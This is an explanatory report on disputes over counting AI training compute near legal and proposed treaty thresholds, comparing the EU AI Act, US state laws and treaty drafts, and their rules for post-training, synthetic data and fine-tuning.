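# Disputes over counting training compute near a treaty threshold

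## Compute limits and why a count close to one is disputed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators use it to decide which models a law covers, and several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would forbid anyone to exceed a fixed amount. No such treaty is in force, but the European Union and three American states attach legal duties to compute thresholds. Under their rules, two careful people can count the same training run and reach different totals. The difference matters little unless the run is close to the threshold, where a choice about what to count or a small measurement error can determine whether the run is lawful.

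### What a training run is

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called its architecture. It is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, the computer combines the tokens of a passage with the parameters to predict the next token, then compares its prediction with the token that follows. In the backward pass, it works back through the same arithmetic to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

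For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it calculates a correction for the parameter and also carries the error back to the previous layer. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the usual formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This architecture estimate requires the model's design and the size of the dataset, but no knowledge of the hardware.

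Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and in doing so learns language and a good deal of general knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for example on worked answers, on human ratings, or by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

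Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A FLOP total does not measure speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. Multiplying speed by time also gives a second way to count a whole run, the hardware estimate C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration, H is the peak speed, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the training achieved.

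### Why lawmakers count operations, and the case against it

Policymakers set thresholds in training compute mainly because researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, and a lower error tends to go with greater ability. The other reasons are practical. Compute combines model size and data size in one figure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give some weight to this advantage. A developer can estimate compute before the run starts, and has to anyway to budget for the chips. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check compute use without seeing the model's design or its data, and that a developer cannot easily cut compute to escape a rule without also getting a weaker model. Runs that use more compute also cost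 more, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler themselves call it a very crude proxy, because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Better algorithms weaken these correlations further by getting more capability from the same number of operations. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

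Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pressed the objection harder in an essay it wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Reasoning training, a form of post-training, has changed this. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and its reasoning model o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. That comparison is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the compute or confirmed that o1-high was built from GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from letting o1-high think for longer when it answers, but this hardly makes training compute a better proxy for capability, because that thinking adds nothing to the training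 total. Search and coding tools likewise make a deployed system more capable without adding to its training compute.

Defenders of thresholds answer that compute only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI grants that this may be enough to justify a threshold, but warns that the count may eventually miss too much even for that. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter", after which evaluations of the model should decide what the developer must do. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks, whether or not it is harmful.

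The answer works well for a law that begins an inquiry, but much less well for a treaty that forbids a run outright, because there is no later stage at which to allow a harmless model. Heim and Koessler hold that compute should not by itself determine the final safety measures, and that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal and the strictest treaty draft, would instead prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, far below any American threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the limit should err low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because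 a compute limit becomes less effective as each operation achieves more. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether such a research ban could hold.

### The thresholds in law and in the treaty drafts

The EU's two figures differ in legal weight. The higher one is in the AI Act itself, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Above that figure, the Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may count with less than 10^23.

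According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, enforcement through fines starts on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model should not be classed as a systemic risk.

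In the United States, California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's comparison of the three. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York first defined these large developers by compute, then switched to revenue, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a move to match California. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

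Congress could still override some state laws on AI development. A discussion draft from June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no general framework by 1 September, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published on 22 October, still lists all three state laws as enacted.

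Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numbers in four. These are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table takes their figures from that comparison.

| Instrument | Total in FLOP | Consequence above it | Status |
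|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Normally a general-purpose model: documentation and copyright duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk: notification, evaluation, incident reports, security | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
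| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | The same, with outside audits for large developers | In force from January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition (10^23 for post-training) | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposal |
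| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | Licence | Proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Prohibition | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | Licence | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Prohibition | Proposal |

The strict limits thus span a factor of a thousand. A run of 5×10^25 FLOP would breach the treaty under two of the drafts, require a licence under the other two, and trigger no duty in California. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively, which needs to be checked separately from total compute.

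### A run 4% under the limit

Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The architecture estimate for this run is 6 × (2×10^10) × (8×10^12), or 9.6×10^23 FLOP, 4% under the limit. About 5,000 A100 chips running at full speed would finish it in a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff, so this run would cost around $700,000.

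Runs like this would probably be common under such a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that many models near today's frontier were trained with only slightly more compute than their proposed limit, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP). A developer who has to cut back from that level has good reason to use nearly all the compute the treaty allows.

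Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, but consider the exact details "not critical" because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 4% gap amounts to about eleven days of growth. Their reasoning works well enough for present laws, because a developer who slips under a reporting threshold this year will be well over it with the next model. A prohibition stops that growth, so runs gather just below the threshold and stay there, which makes the details of counting critical.

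Parties can disagree about the example run in three ways, and evidence that would settle one dispute may be useless in another.

The parties may disagree about what the total includes. The developer's figure of 9.6×10^23 FLOP is 4×10^22 below the threshold, but it covers only a single pass through the training data. Post-training alone could use up the margin. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that post-training usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, which would bring this run to 9.7×10^23. In the largest language-model case they knew of, it took about 14%, which would bring the run to 1.09×10^24. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a later reasoning model, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and the same share here would give 1.15×10^24. Heim and Koessler would exclude all of this post-training compute, whereas the EU counts cumulatively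 and includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The parties may also disagree about whether to count abandoned attempts and compute that went into an older model from which this one learned. Even perfect records of every chip might not bring them closer to agreement, because they disagree about what the treaty means.

An inspector and a developer may agree on what belongs in the total and still measure it differently. Suppose the inspector estimates compute from the hardware, and the developer's true utilisation was 40% of peak speed. If the inspector assumes 42%, the estimate comes out at 1.008×10^24 and the lawful run looks like a breach. The same error would not affect a check for whether a data centre had used ten times its allowance. The architecture estimate is also imprecise, because 6PD is a rule of thumb that leaves out some of the arithmetic a real model performs. Better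 logs and an agreed formula can narrow these disputes, but no instrument will remove them entirely.

The parties must decide who should bear the risk of a mistake when a count remains uncertain. Suppose both sides accept 9.6×10^23 as the best estimate, with a margin of error of 10% either way. The true figure then lies between about 8.6×10^23 and 1.06×10^24. An enforcer who acts only on proof of a breach would let the run pass, along with many others that were really over the limit. Demanding proof of compliance instead would punish developers who kept to the limit, or in practice force them to plan for a lower number than the one in the treaty. Under current law the choice has fairly minor consequences, because a European provider who is unsure about 10^25 can notify and argue its case. Under a prohibition, the enforcer must either tolerate possible breaches or accuse a state that may have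 done nothing wrong. The draft by Scher and colleagues eases this problem in one respect, because the example run is far above their monitoring threshold of 10^22 and inspectors would at least have known of it from the start.

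## Three definitions of training compute

The parties must agree on which operations to count before anyone can judge the example run. The update count, the narrowest definition, includes only the operations that directly update the final model's parameters. The capability count includes every operation that contributed to what the model can do, such as generating its training data. The project count includes all the compute the developer used while developing the model, including failed attempts and tests.

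Suppose the developer of the example run used 9.6×10^23 FLOP on pre-training and 2×10^22 on post-training. A second model used 3×10^22 to write part of the training text, and trial runs and tests took 10^23. The update count is 9.8×10^23, just under a limit of 10^24. The capability count is 1.01×10^24 and the project count is 1.11×10^24, so the run breaches the limit under either of those definitions, even though all three counts use the same accurate measurements.

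### Operations that update the final model

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the update count. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their advice is not the Commission's position. They propose three rules, labelled R1 to R3.

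Under R1, developers must count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model, and may exclude the rest. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates inputs for that particular model that depend on the model's current state.

The question about the model's current state can change the total enormously. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. For each move, its search through possible continuations took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took only about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would capture about 0.2% of that compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced suited the program as it was then and would have been much less useful for training a different one. They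 leave out data that any developer could reuse. They describe their approach as inclusion by default, but it excludes any activity that fails both questions, however much compute it used or however much it helped.

R2 requires the developer to report both an architecture estimate and a hardware estimate. The regulator compares their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold, and treats a wide gap between the estimates as a possible sign of undercounting. Erben and colleagues give this rule in the body of the study, but their annex of model guidance for regulators uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. The slip would hardly matter under a reporting rule, but it could change whether a training run exceeds a limit. If the two estimates were 8.5×10^23 and 1.19×10^24, the geometric mean would be 1.006×10^24, above the example limit, and the harmonic mean would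 be 9.92×10^23, below it.

Under R3, developers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them because of a particular risk. The 20% comes from measurement error. In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed on average by a factor of 1.4. Taking the geometric mean of the two results reduces this to about 1.18, or 18%, which Erben and colleagues rounded up to 20%. They reason that smaller items would fall within the error anyway, and that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten.

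That reasoning does not carry over to a run just below a prohibition. If 9.6×10^23 FLOP is 80% of the true total, the true total is 1.2×10^24. The cut-off can also leave important work uncounted. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero a reasoning model could go untracked, because Epoch AI estimates it was only a sixth of the combined total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that post-training that uses little compute can greatly improve specific capabilities, so they let the authority ask for more.

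*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, comes close to the update count but offers no general definition. The Forum leaves out discarded versions of a model because no information from them goes explicitly into the final one. It adds up the compute of separately trained models only if the developer then trains them jointly, so a chat model and the filter that screens its answers have separate totals. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a tolerance larger than the example run's margin. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one about every six months. This is a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, but under a prohibition each of those variants would be a breach.

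California's SB 53 is also close to the update count, because its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, all of which change parameters. The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs, and the word "include" leaves room to argue about whether they count. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, referred only to the operations used to train the model.

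The argument for the update count is that a threshold is meant to predict capability, which depends on a model's parameters, and only training changes those. Other work either leaves no trace in the model or produces something that other models can use too, so nobody can say how much of it to attribute to this one. On the last point, Erben and colleagues make a good case that even a regulator with full records of every auxiliary model could not convert an improvement in the training data into a number of operations.

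The weaker step is from parameters to training. Training puts what the data contain into the parameters, and another model may have used a great deal of compute to produce those data. That model's share is difficult to work out, but this does not mean it is zero.

### Operations that contributed to capability

EU law starts from the broader idea. Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how the articles are read, covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave out synthetic data generation, but they concede that the recital suggests counting it.

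In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned the recital into a general rule that providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This rule is based on the compute's effect, whereas the recital is based on its purpose. The difference matters for failed experiments, which developers run to improve the model but which may contribute nothing to it. The Commission excludes compute that helped only by teaching the engineers something, as well as purely diagnostic work such as evaluations.

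Other exclusions fit the general rule less well. The compute that trained a teacher model surely contributed to what its student can do, but the provider doesn't have to count it. The Commission does explain that it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. In practice, the EU uses a capability count with exceptions, some of which it makes because the compute would be too hard to trace. The Commission adds that the list may change as technology evolves.

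The capability count applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Below that level, including for the test at 10^23, the European Commission uses the update count, so the same model can have two correct totals. Suppose a provider uses 9×10^24 FLOP for training and 2×10^24 for generating private data. The model's update count is 9×10^24, but its capability count is 1.1×10^25, and the Commission uses the capability count to decide whether to presume systemic risk.

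The case for the capability count also rests on the aim of predicting capability. Developers can make a model more capable through work that doesn't change its parameters. If the law doesn't count the compute used for that work, regulators will misjudge which models are the strongest, and developers will have an incentive to shift more compute to it. The total should therefore include all compute that contributed to the model's capability.

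Contribution has no natural stopping point. A model may learn from data that an older model wrote, and the older model may have learned from a still older one. Nearly everything a laboratory does helps its models a little. Without the Commission's list of exceptions, two honest providers could apply the general rule to identical projects and count different amounts of compute.

### Everything the project spent

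*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles. The first is that developers should count all the compute and technical costs they actually incur in developing a model. Developers would count multiplications by zero, which the chips perform even though the model could in theory do without them. They would also count data preparation, which happens outside the training run, and rejected versions of the model, although the final one does not descend from them. Companies that formally collaborate on a model would count as a single developer, so they could not stay under a threshold by dividing the project.

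The remaining principles narrow the rule or make it workable:

- Developers may leave out the cost of open resources that others provide free of charge, whose origins are often untraceable and which anyone can use. Regulators may still want to count something the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and start again from zero.
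- They may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- They may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
- They must produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
- Money and compute should have separate thresholds, because a developer can trade one for the other. Text written by a machine is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while text written by people is expensive and takes none.
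- Regulators should revise the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every quarter or half-year.

The main argument for the project count is that developers have an incentive to move compute into any activity a rule leaves out. Casper and colleagues reject the Forum's exclusion of discarded branches because they think it would let developers hide a substantial part of their work. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. The model was trained partly using R1, another DeepSeek model, whose cost the company had not reported.

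The example also shows why a project count is difficult. DeepSeek had built R1 on the base version of V3, so each model was used to make the other. Adding each model's full training compute to the other's total would count the same operations twice.

The point about incentives is sound, since an exemption is dangerous when developers can move useful work into it. But it does not justify counting everything, because it does not show that an abandoned run made the final model more capable. Erben and colleagues treat such runs as contributions to general knowledge, much like the earlier research behind a new model. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that basic research is a grey area, and rely on the itemised reports to keep developers honest about it.

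### Attribution, gaming and measurement

Attribution is easiest under the update count, because each operation that changes a model's parameters belongs to an identifiable model. The project count needs a rule for dividing shared work. Suppose a laboratory spends 2×10^23 FLOP on research that serves ten models, including the example run. If a tenth of this is assigned to the run, its total rises to 9.8×10^23 and it remains lawful. If all of it is assigned to the run, the total is 1.16×10^24. Neither division is more accurate, so the treaty would have to specify one.

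The definitions rank in roughly the reverse order by how hard they are to game. A strict limit on the update count gives a developer an incentive to put more compute into teacher models and reusable data. The project count removes most of that incentive but creates others, since a developer could relabel the work as general research or start from an open model that an unrelated laboratory trained. The capability count catches more than the update count, but it relies on the developer to report honestly what contributed.

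A developer can calculate the update count before a run begins from the number of parameters and the planned number of tokens, plus an allowance for post-training. It cannot know the project total in advance, because it does not know how many attempts will fail. This is a serious weakness in a prohibition, because a developer needs to know that a run is lawful before starting it. The European Commission asks providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the main pre-training run and then monitor it throughout the model's life. But a provider that underestimates can notify the Commission late in the process, whereas a developer under a treaty would have to abandon the model.

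An inspector who has only the hardware logs faces the opposite problem. The logs cover every operation on the chips, but Erben and colleagues note that the logs cannot show which technique used which operations. To reach the update count, the inspector has to find out which jobs trained the final model, and that may mean reading code the developer wants to keep secret. A project total requires less of this investigation, at least in a data centre used for only one project. Logs don't help if the developer bought the work from a supplier, for example by paying to query a closed model. In that case, Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute.

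The update count with the extra question from R1 looks the most workable of the three for a limit that forbids runs, mainly because a developer can plan around it. It would need a separate rule for data generation and teacher models, or the limit would soon become much less effective. The total from the hardware logs could be used to check the count, with the developer explaining any large difference.

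### Whether safety work should count

If safety work counts toward the total, a developer near a limit can save compute by doing less of it. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided they do not also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering images of child abuse out of the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. Developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check.

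Erben and colleagues advise against exempting compute used for safety techniques. They argue that safety and capability techniques are often hard to tell apart, and that a safety technique can itself make a model more capable. Exempting its compute would make the total less coherent and less useful as a sign of capability.

The disagreement is limited to training meant to make a model safer. Testing a finished model does not change its parameters, so the update count already excludes it, as it does data filtering. The EU's exclusion for diagnostic work also covers testing. A project count needs the exemption for both activities, because otherwise it would add the compute used for every test to the developer's total.

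On this point, the evidence favours Erben and colleagues. They examine preference training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI. This training teaches a model to favour the answers that graders rated higher, and developers use similar methods to teach refusals. Tülu's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, and the graders were rating usefulness rather than safety, but it shows how the same technique can be used for both capability and safety.

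The same case suggests that counting safety training would discourage very little of it. Tülu's preference training took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of 1% of the model's total of 4×10^25. Even if safety training took 1% of the example run's pre-training compute, it would add 9.6×10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the remaining margin. The concern would be more serious if safety training came to need much more compute, or if a developer had already used up its margin. However, an unlimited exemption would let a developer label a very large run as safety training, and inspectors would have to examine the run itself to judge its purpose. A treaty could exempt testing at little risk, but for safety training a small fixed allowance would be safer than an open exemption.

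### What a treaty has to settle

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their compute, provided the result is accurate within 30% in their "best judgement", and expects them to document their assumptions. The EU can leave the method open because a single authority applies the rules and the Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The Commission's AI Office also has time for technical discussions with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has mainly relied on these discussions and expects to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

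Treaty parties may have no common authority or court, and each may want to protect its own developers. If every state uses its own judgement, one can approve a run that its rival considers illegal, and both can cite the same text. The treaty therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to a model, a training run or a project, and whose compute counts when several companies or countries work together. Its test should depend on something an inspector can establish from records, such as whether an operation updated the parameters, rather than on a developer's intention to improve the model, which is much easier to deny.

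The text must also cover techniques that the drafters did not foresee. Under a rule of inclusion, a new technique's operations count until the parties agree to exempt them. Under a rule of exclusion, developers can use the technique freely during negotiations, which one state could prolong for its own benefit. Inclusion is the safer default for a prohibition, although it may delay harmless research.

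The parties must settle small conventions with the same care, including which of the two estimates to use or how to average them, whether minor items may be left out, and how to round. The EU asks for two significant figures in a notification, but at that precision a run of 1.04×10^24 FLOP would appear as exactly 1.0×10^24.

Finally, someone must have the power to amend the rules. The European Commission can revise or withdraw its guidelines on its own, and has promised to review them when experience or technology requires it. No revision has been confirmed so far in 2026. In early May, the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from 30 July, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes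 the same 10^23 criterion, so the dates are weak evidence of a new text.

The higher threshold has been no quicker to change. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure, and both experts and EU governments have urged it to. As of April it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A treaty that needed every party's consent for each amendment would probably change even more slowly, unless the parties put the counting rules in a technical annex that a smaller body could update.

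## Fine-tuning and when a run ends

A treaty must also define when the count stops. Developers usually keep training a model after releasing it, sometimes for years, to correct faults, add recent knowledge and teach new skills. If they publish the weights (the model's learned parameters), other companies can train it further too. Engineers call this further training fine-tuning, at least when it uses a smaller, more specialised dataset than the original training.

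A treaty can keep one cumulative total for a model's whole life, or it can count each modification separately against its own limit. The example run has 4×10^22 FLOP left below the limit of 10^24, so under a lifetime count the developer can train the model on about 330 billion more tokens. Monthly updates for a year, each on 750 billion new tokens, would take 9×10^22 FLOP apiece. The first would bring the lifetime total to 1.05×10^24 FLOP and breach the limit. If the treaty instead set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP per update, all twelve would be lawful, although together they would take 1.08×10^24 FLOP, more than the treaty allows for an entirely new model, and bring the model's total to 2.04×10^24.

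Counting each fine-tuning run separately gives developers a reason to split a large modification into smaller runs. Splitting is easy because the training computation has no built-in boundary between one modification and the next. A developer can stop after any step, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that point) and resume the next day under a new name.

A lifetime count removes this incentive but makes a model close to the limit almost impossible to maintain. A developer who finds a dangerous fault after release may not have enough compute left under the limit to train it away, and would have to start again with a smaller model. A lifetime count also cannot sensibly be applied to models that were over the limit before the treaty existed.

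### How much training now follows pre-training

The choice mattered less when post-training was tiny. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large open model Meta released in 2024, took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training. They call this an educated guess because they had to assume the length of the training examples and how many the model saw per step.

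DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, is the usual evidence that the share has risen. The common figure is 20%, but sources disagree about what it is a share of. Erben and colleagues describe it as 20% of the whole compute budget, which would be 25% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI describes it as 20% of pre-training compute. For the example run, the first definition gives a total of 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The second gives 1.92×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning and a total of 1.15×10^24 FLOP. Both totals are breaches under a lifetime count, but a treaty that set its allowance as a percentage would have to specify whether it was a percentage of pre-training or of the whole budget.

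Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even at tenfold every five months, reasoning training that began at 20% of pre-training compute would overtake it in about five months. That rate cannot last, because once reasoning training takes up most of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. Still, the 20% figure looks like one taken early in a period of rapid growth.

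The later figures come from Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. In May it released Composer 2.5, built on the same base. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85%, nearly six times the base's share.

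These shares do not show how the largest laboratories divide their compute. Composer is a specialised product, and Cursor's part includes more than reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a stage of further pre-training on a large dataset, and Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), mentions both "continued pretraining" and "high-compute RL training". Erben and colleagues note that most developers publish no breakdown. Still, the two Composer models are good evidence that modifying a model can now take far more compute than training the original. Rules written around a 1% share handle this case worst.

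### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission uses a lifetime count for the company that made the model and a separate count for everyone else. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. All later development by that company or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. So if the developer of the example run makes the twelve monthly updates itself, their compute is added to that of the original run.

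Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, or 3.2×10^23 FLOP for the example run. A company that exceeds this threshold takes on a provider's duties, though for a model without systemic risk the documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

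The Commission chose a fraction because the compute for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training on the same data takes about twenty times as much compute on a model of 400 billion parameters as on one of 20 billion. A fixed number of operations would therefore regulate modifiers of large models for the same work that modifiers of small ones could do freely. This is a fair reason for using a fraction to decide who should write the documentation, but a weaker one for a treaty, whose drafters may well want to be stricter about large models.

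When the Commission issued the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the test, and the law firm Slaughter and May called the figure quite high. On Cursor's own numbers, Composer 2 would reach nine times that figure. Cursor's legal status as a provider would still depend on whether it offers the model in the EU and whether a coding model is general enough to be covered.

The guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together. If one company makes the twelve updates to the example model and the Commission assesses each one separately, none comes near 3.2×10^23. If it adds them together, the company becomes a provider with the fourth update. The question is harder when different companies modify a model in turn. If each uses just under a third of the compute that went into the model it receives, eight modifications raise the total almost tenfold without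 making any of the companies a provider.

The test can also miss a model that crosses the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and another company uses 2.5×10^24 more to modify it. The total of 1.05×10^25 is above the threshold, but the modification used less than a third of the original compute, and the first provider does not have to count work that others did. The Commission could still act, since its test is only indicative. Under a treaty, a state defending its own developer would probably insist on the one-third figure.

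### A separate limit for models already released

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for other training runs. They set a separate limit because of models that already exist. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using the published models, but inspectors could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale, because that takes many chips.

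A lifetime count would be unenforceable here. Every one of those models is already over the limit, so even an hour of fine-tuning on a single chip would be a breach, and the treaty could not detect it. The EU's fraction would be too lenient. A third of Llama 3 405B's pre-training is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, thirteen times what the draft allows for a new model. A fixed figure is the only one of the three approaches that is both enforceable and strict for old models. It is so strict that Meta's original fine-tuning of Llama 3, at 1% of pre-training, would have exceeded it more than threefold.

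The draft is less convincing for new models. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the 10^23 limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but their definition of post-training covers any training run after a model's pre-training. Under that definition, the example run's reinforcement learning, which uses 1.92×10^23, is itself a breach. The developer could comply by splitting it into two runs of 9.6×10^22, since neither the definitions nor the article on training has a rule for adding successive runs. The twelve monthly updates would also comply. Inspectors would know about them beforehand, because runs of that size need advance approval, and could refuse to approve the series. But the refusal would be discretionary, and a developer could reasonably reply that every run was within the limit.

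The order of the work also matters, because the definition counts reinforcement learning as pre-training if it takes place before the model is adapted to any particular task or field. A developer who uses 7.5×10^23 FLOP on text and 2×10^23 on reinforcement learning uses 9.5×10^23 in total, which is below the main limit. The project is lawful if the reinforcement learning counts as pre-training, but it is a breach if the same computation counts as post-training.

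Even the size of one update can be disputed. To save compute, developers often freeze most of a model's parameters and train only a small part. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of the usual six, because the computer doesn't have to calculate a correction to that parameter. An update that comes to 1.2×10^23 FLOP by the usual formula would take about 8×10^22 if nearly all the parameters were frozen. A limit on modifications therefore needs its own counting formula.

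### The second threshold in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against serious harm from the modified version.

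The second threshold was thus 30% of the first, close to the EU's one-third, but it was a fixed number, so a modifier could apply it without knowing how much compute the base model had taken. This definition also did not say how to treat a series of updates.

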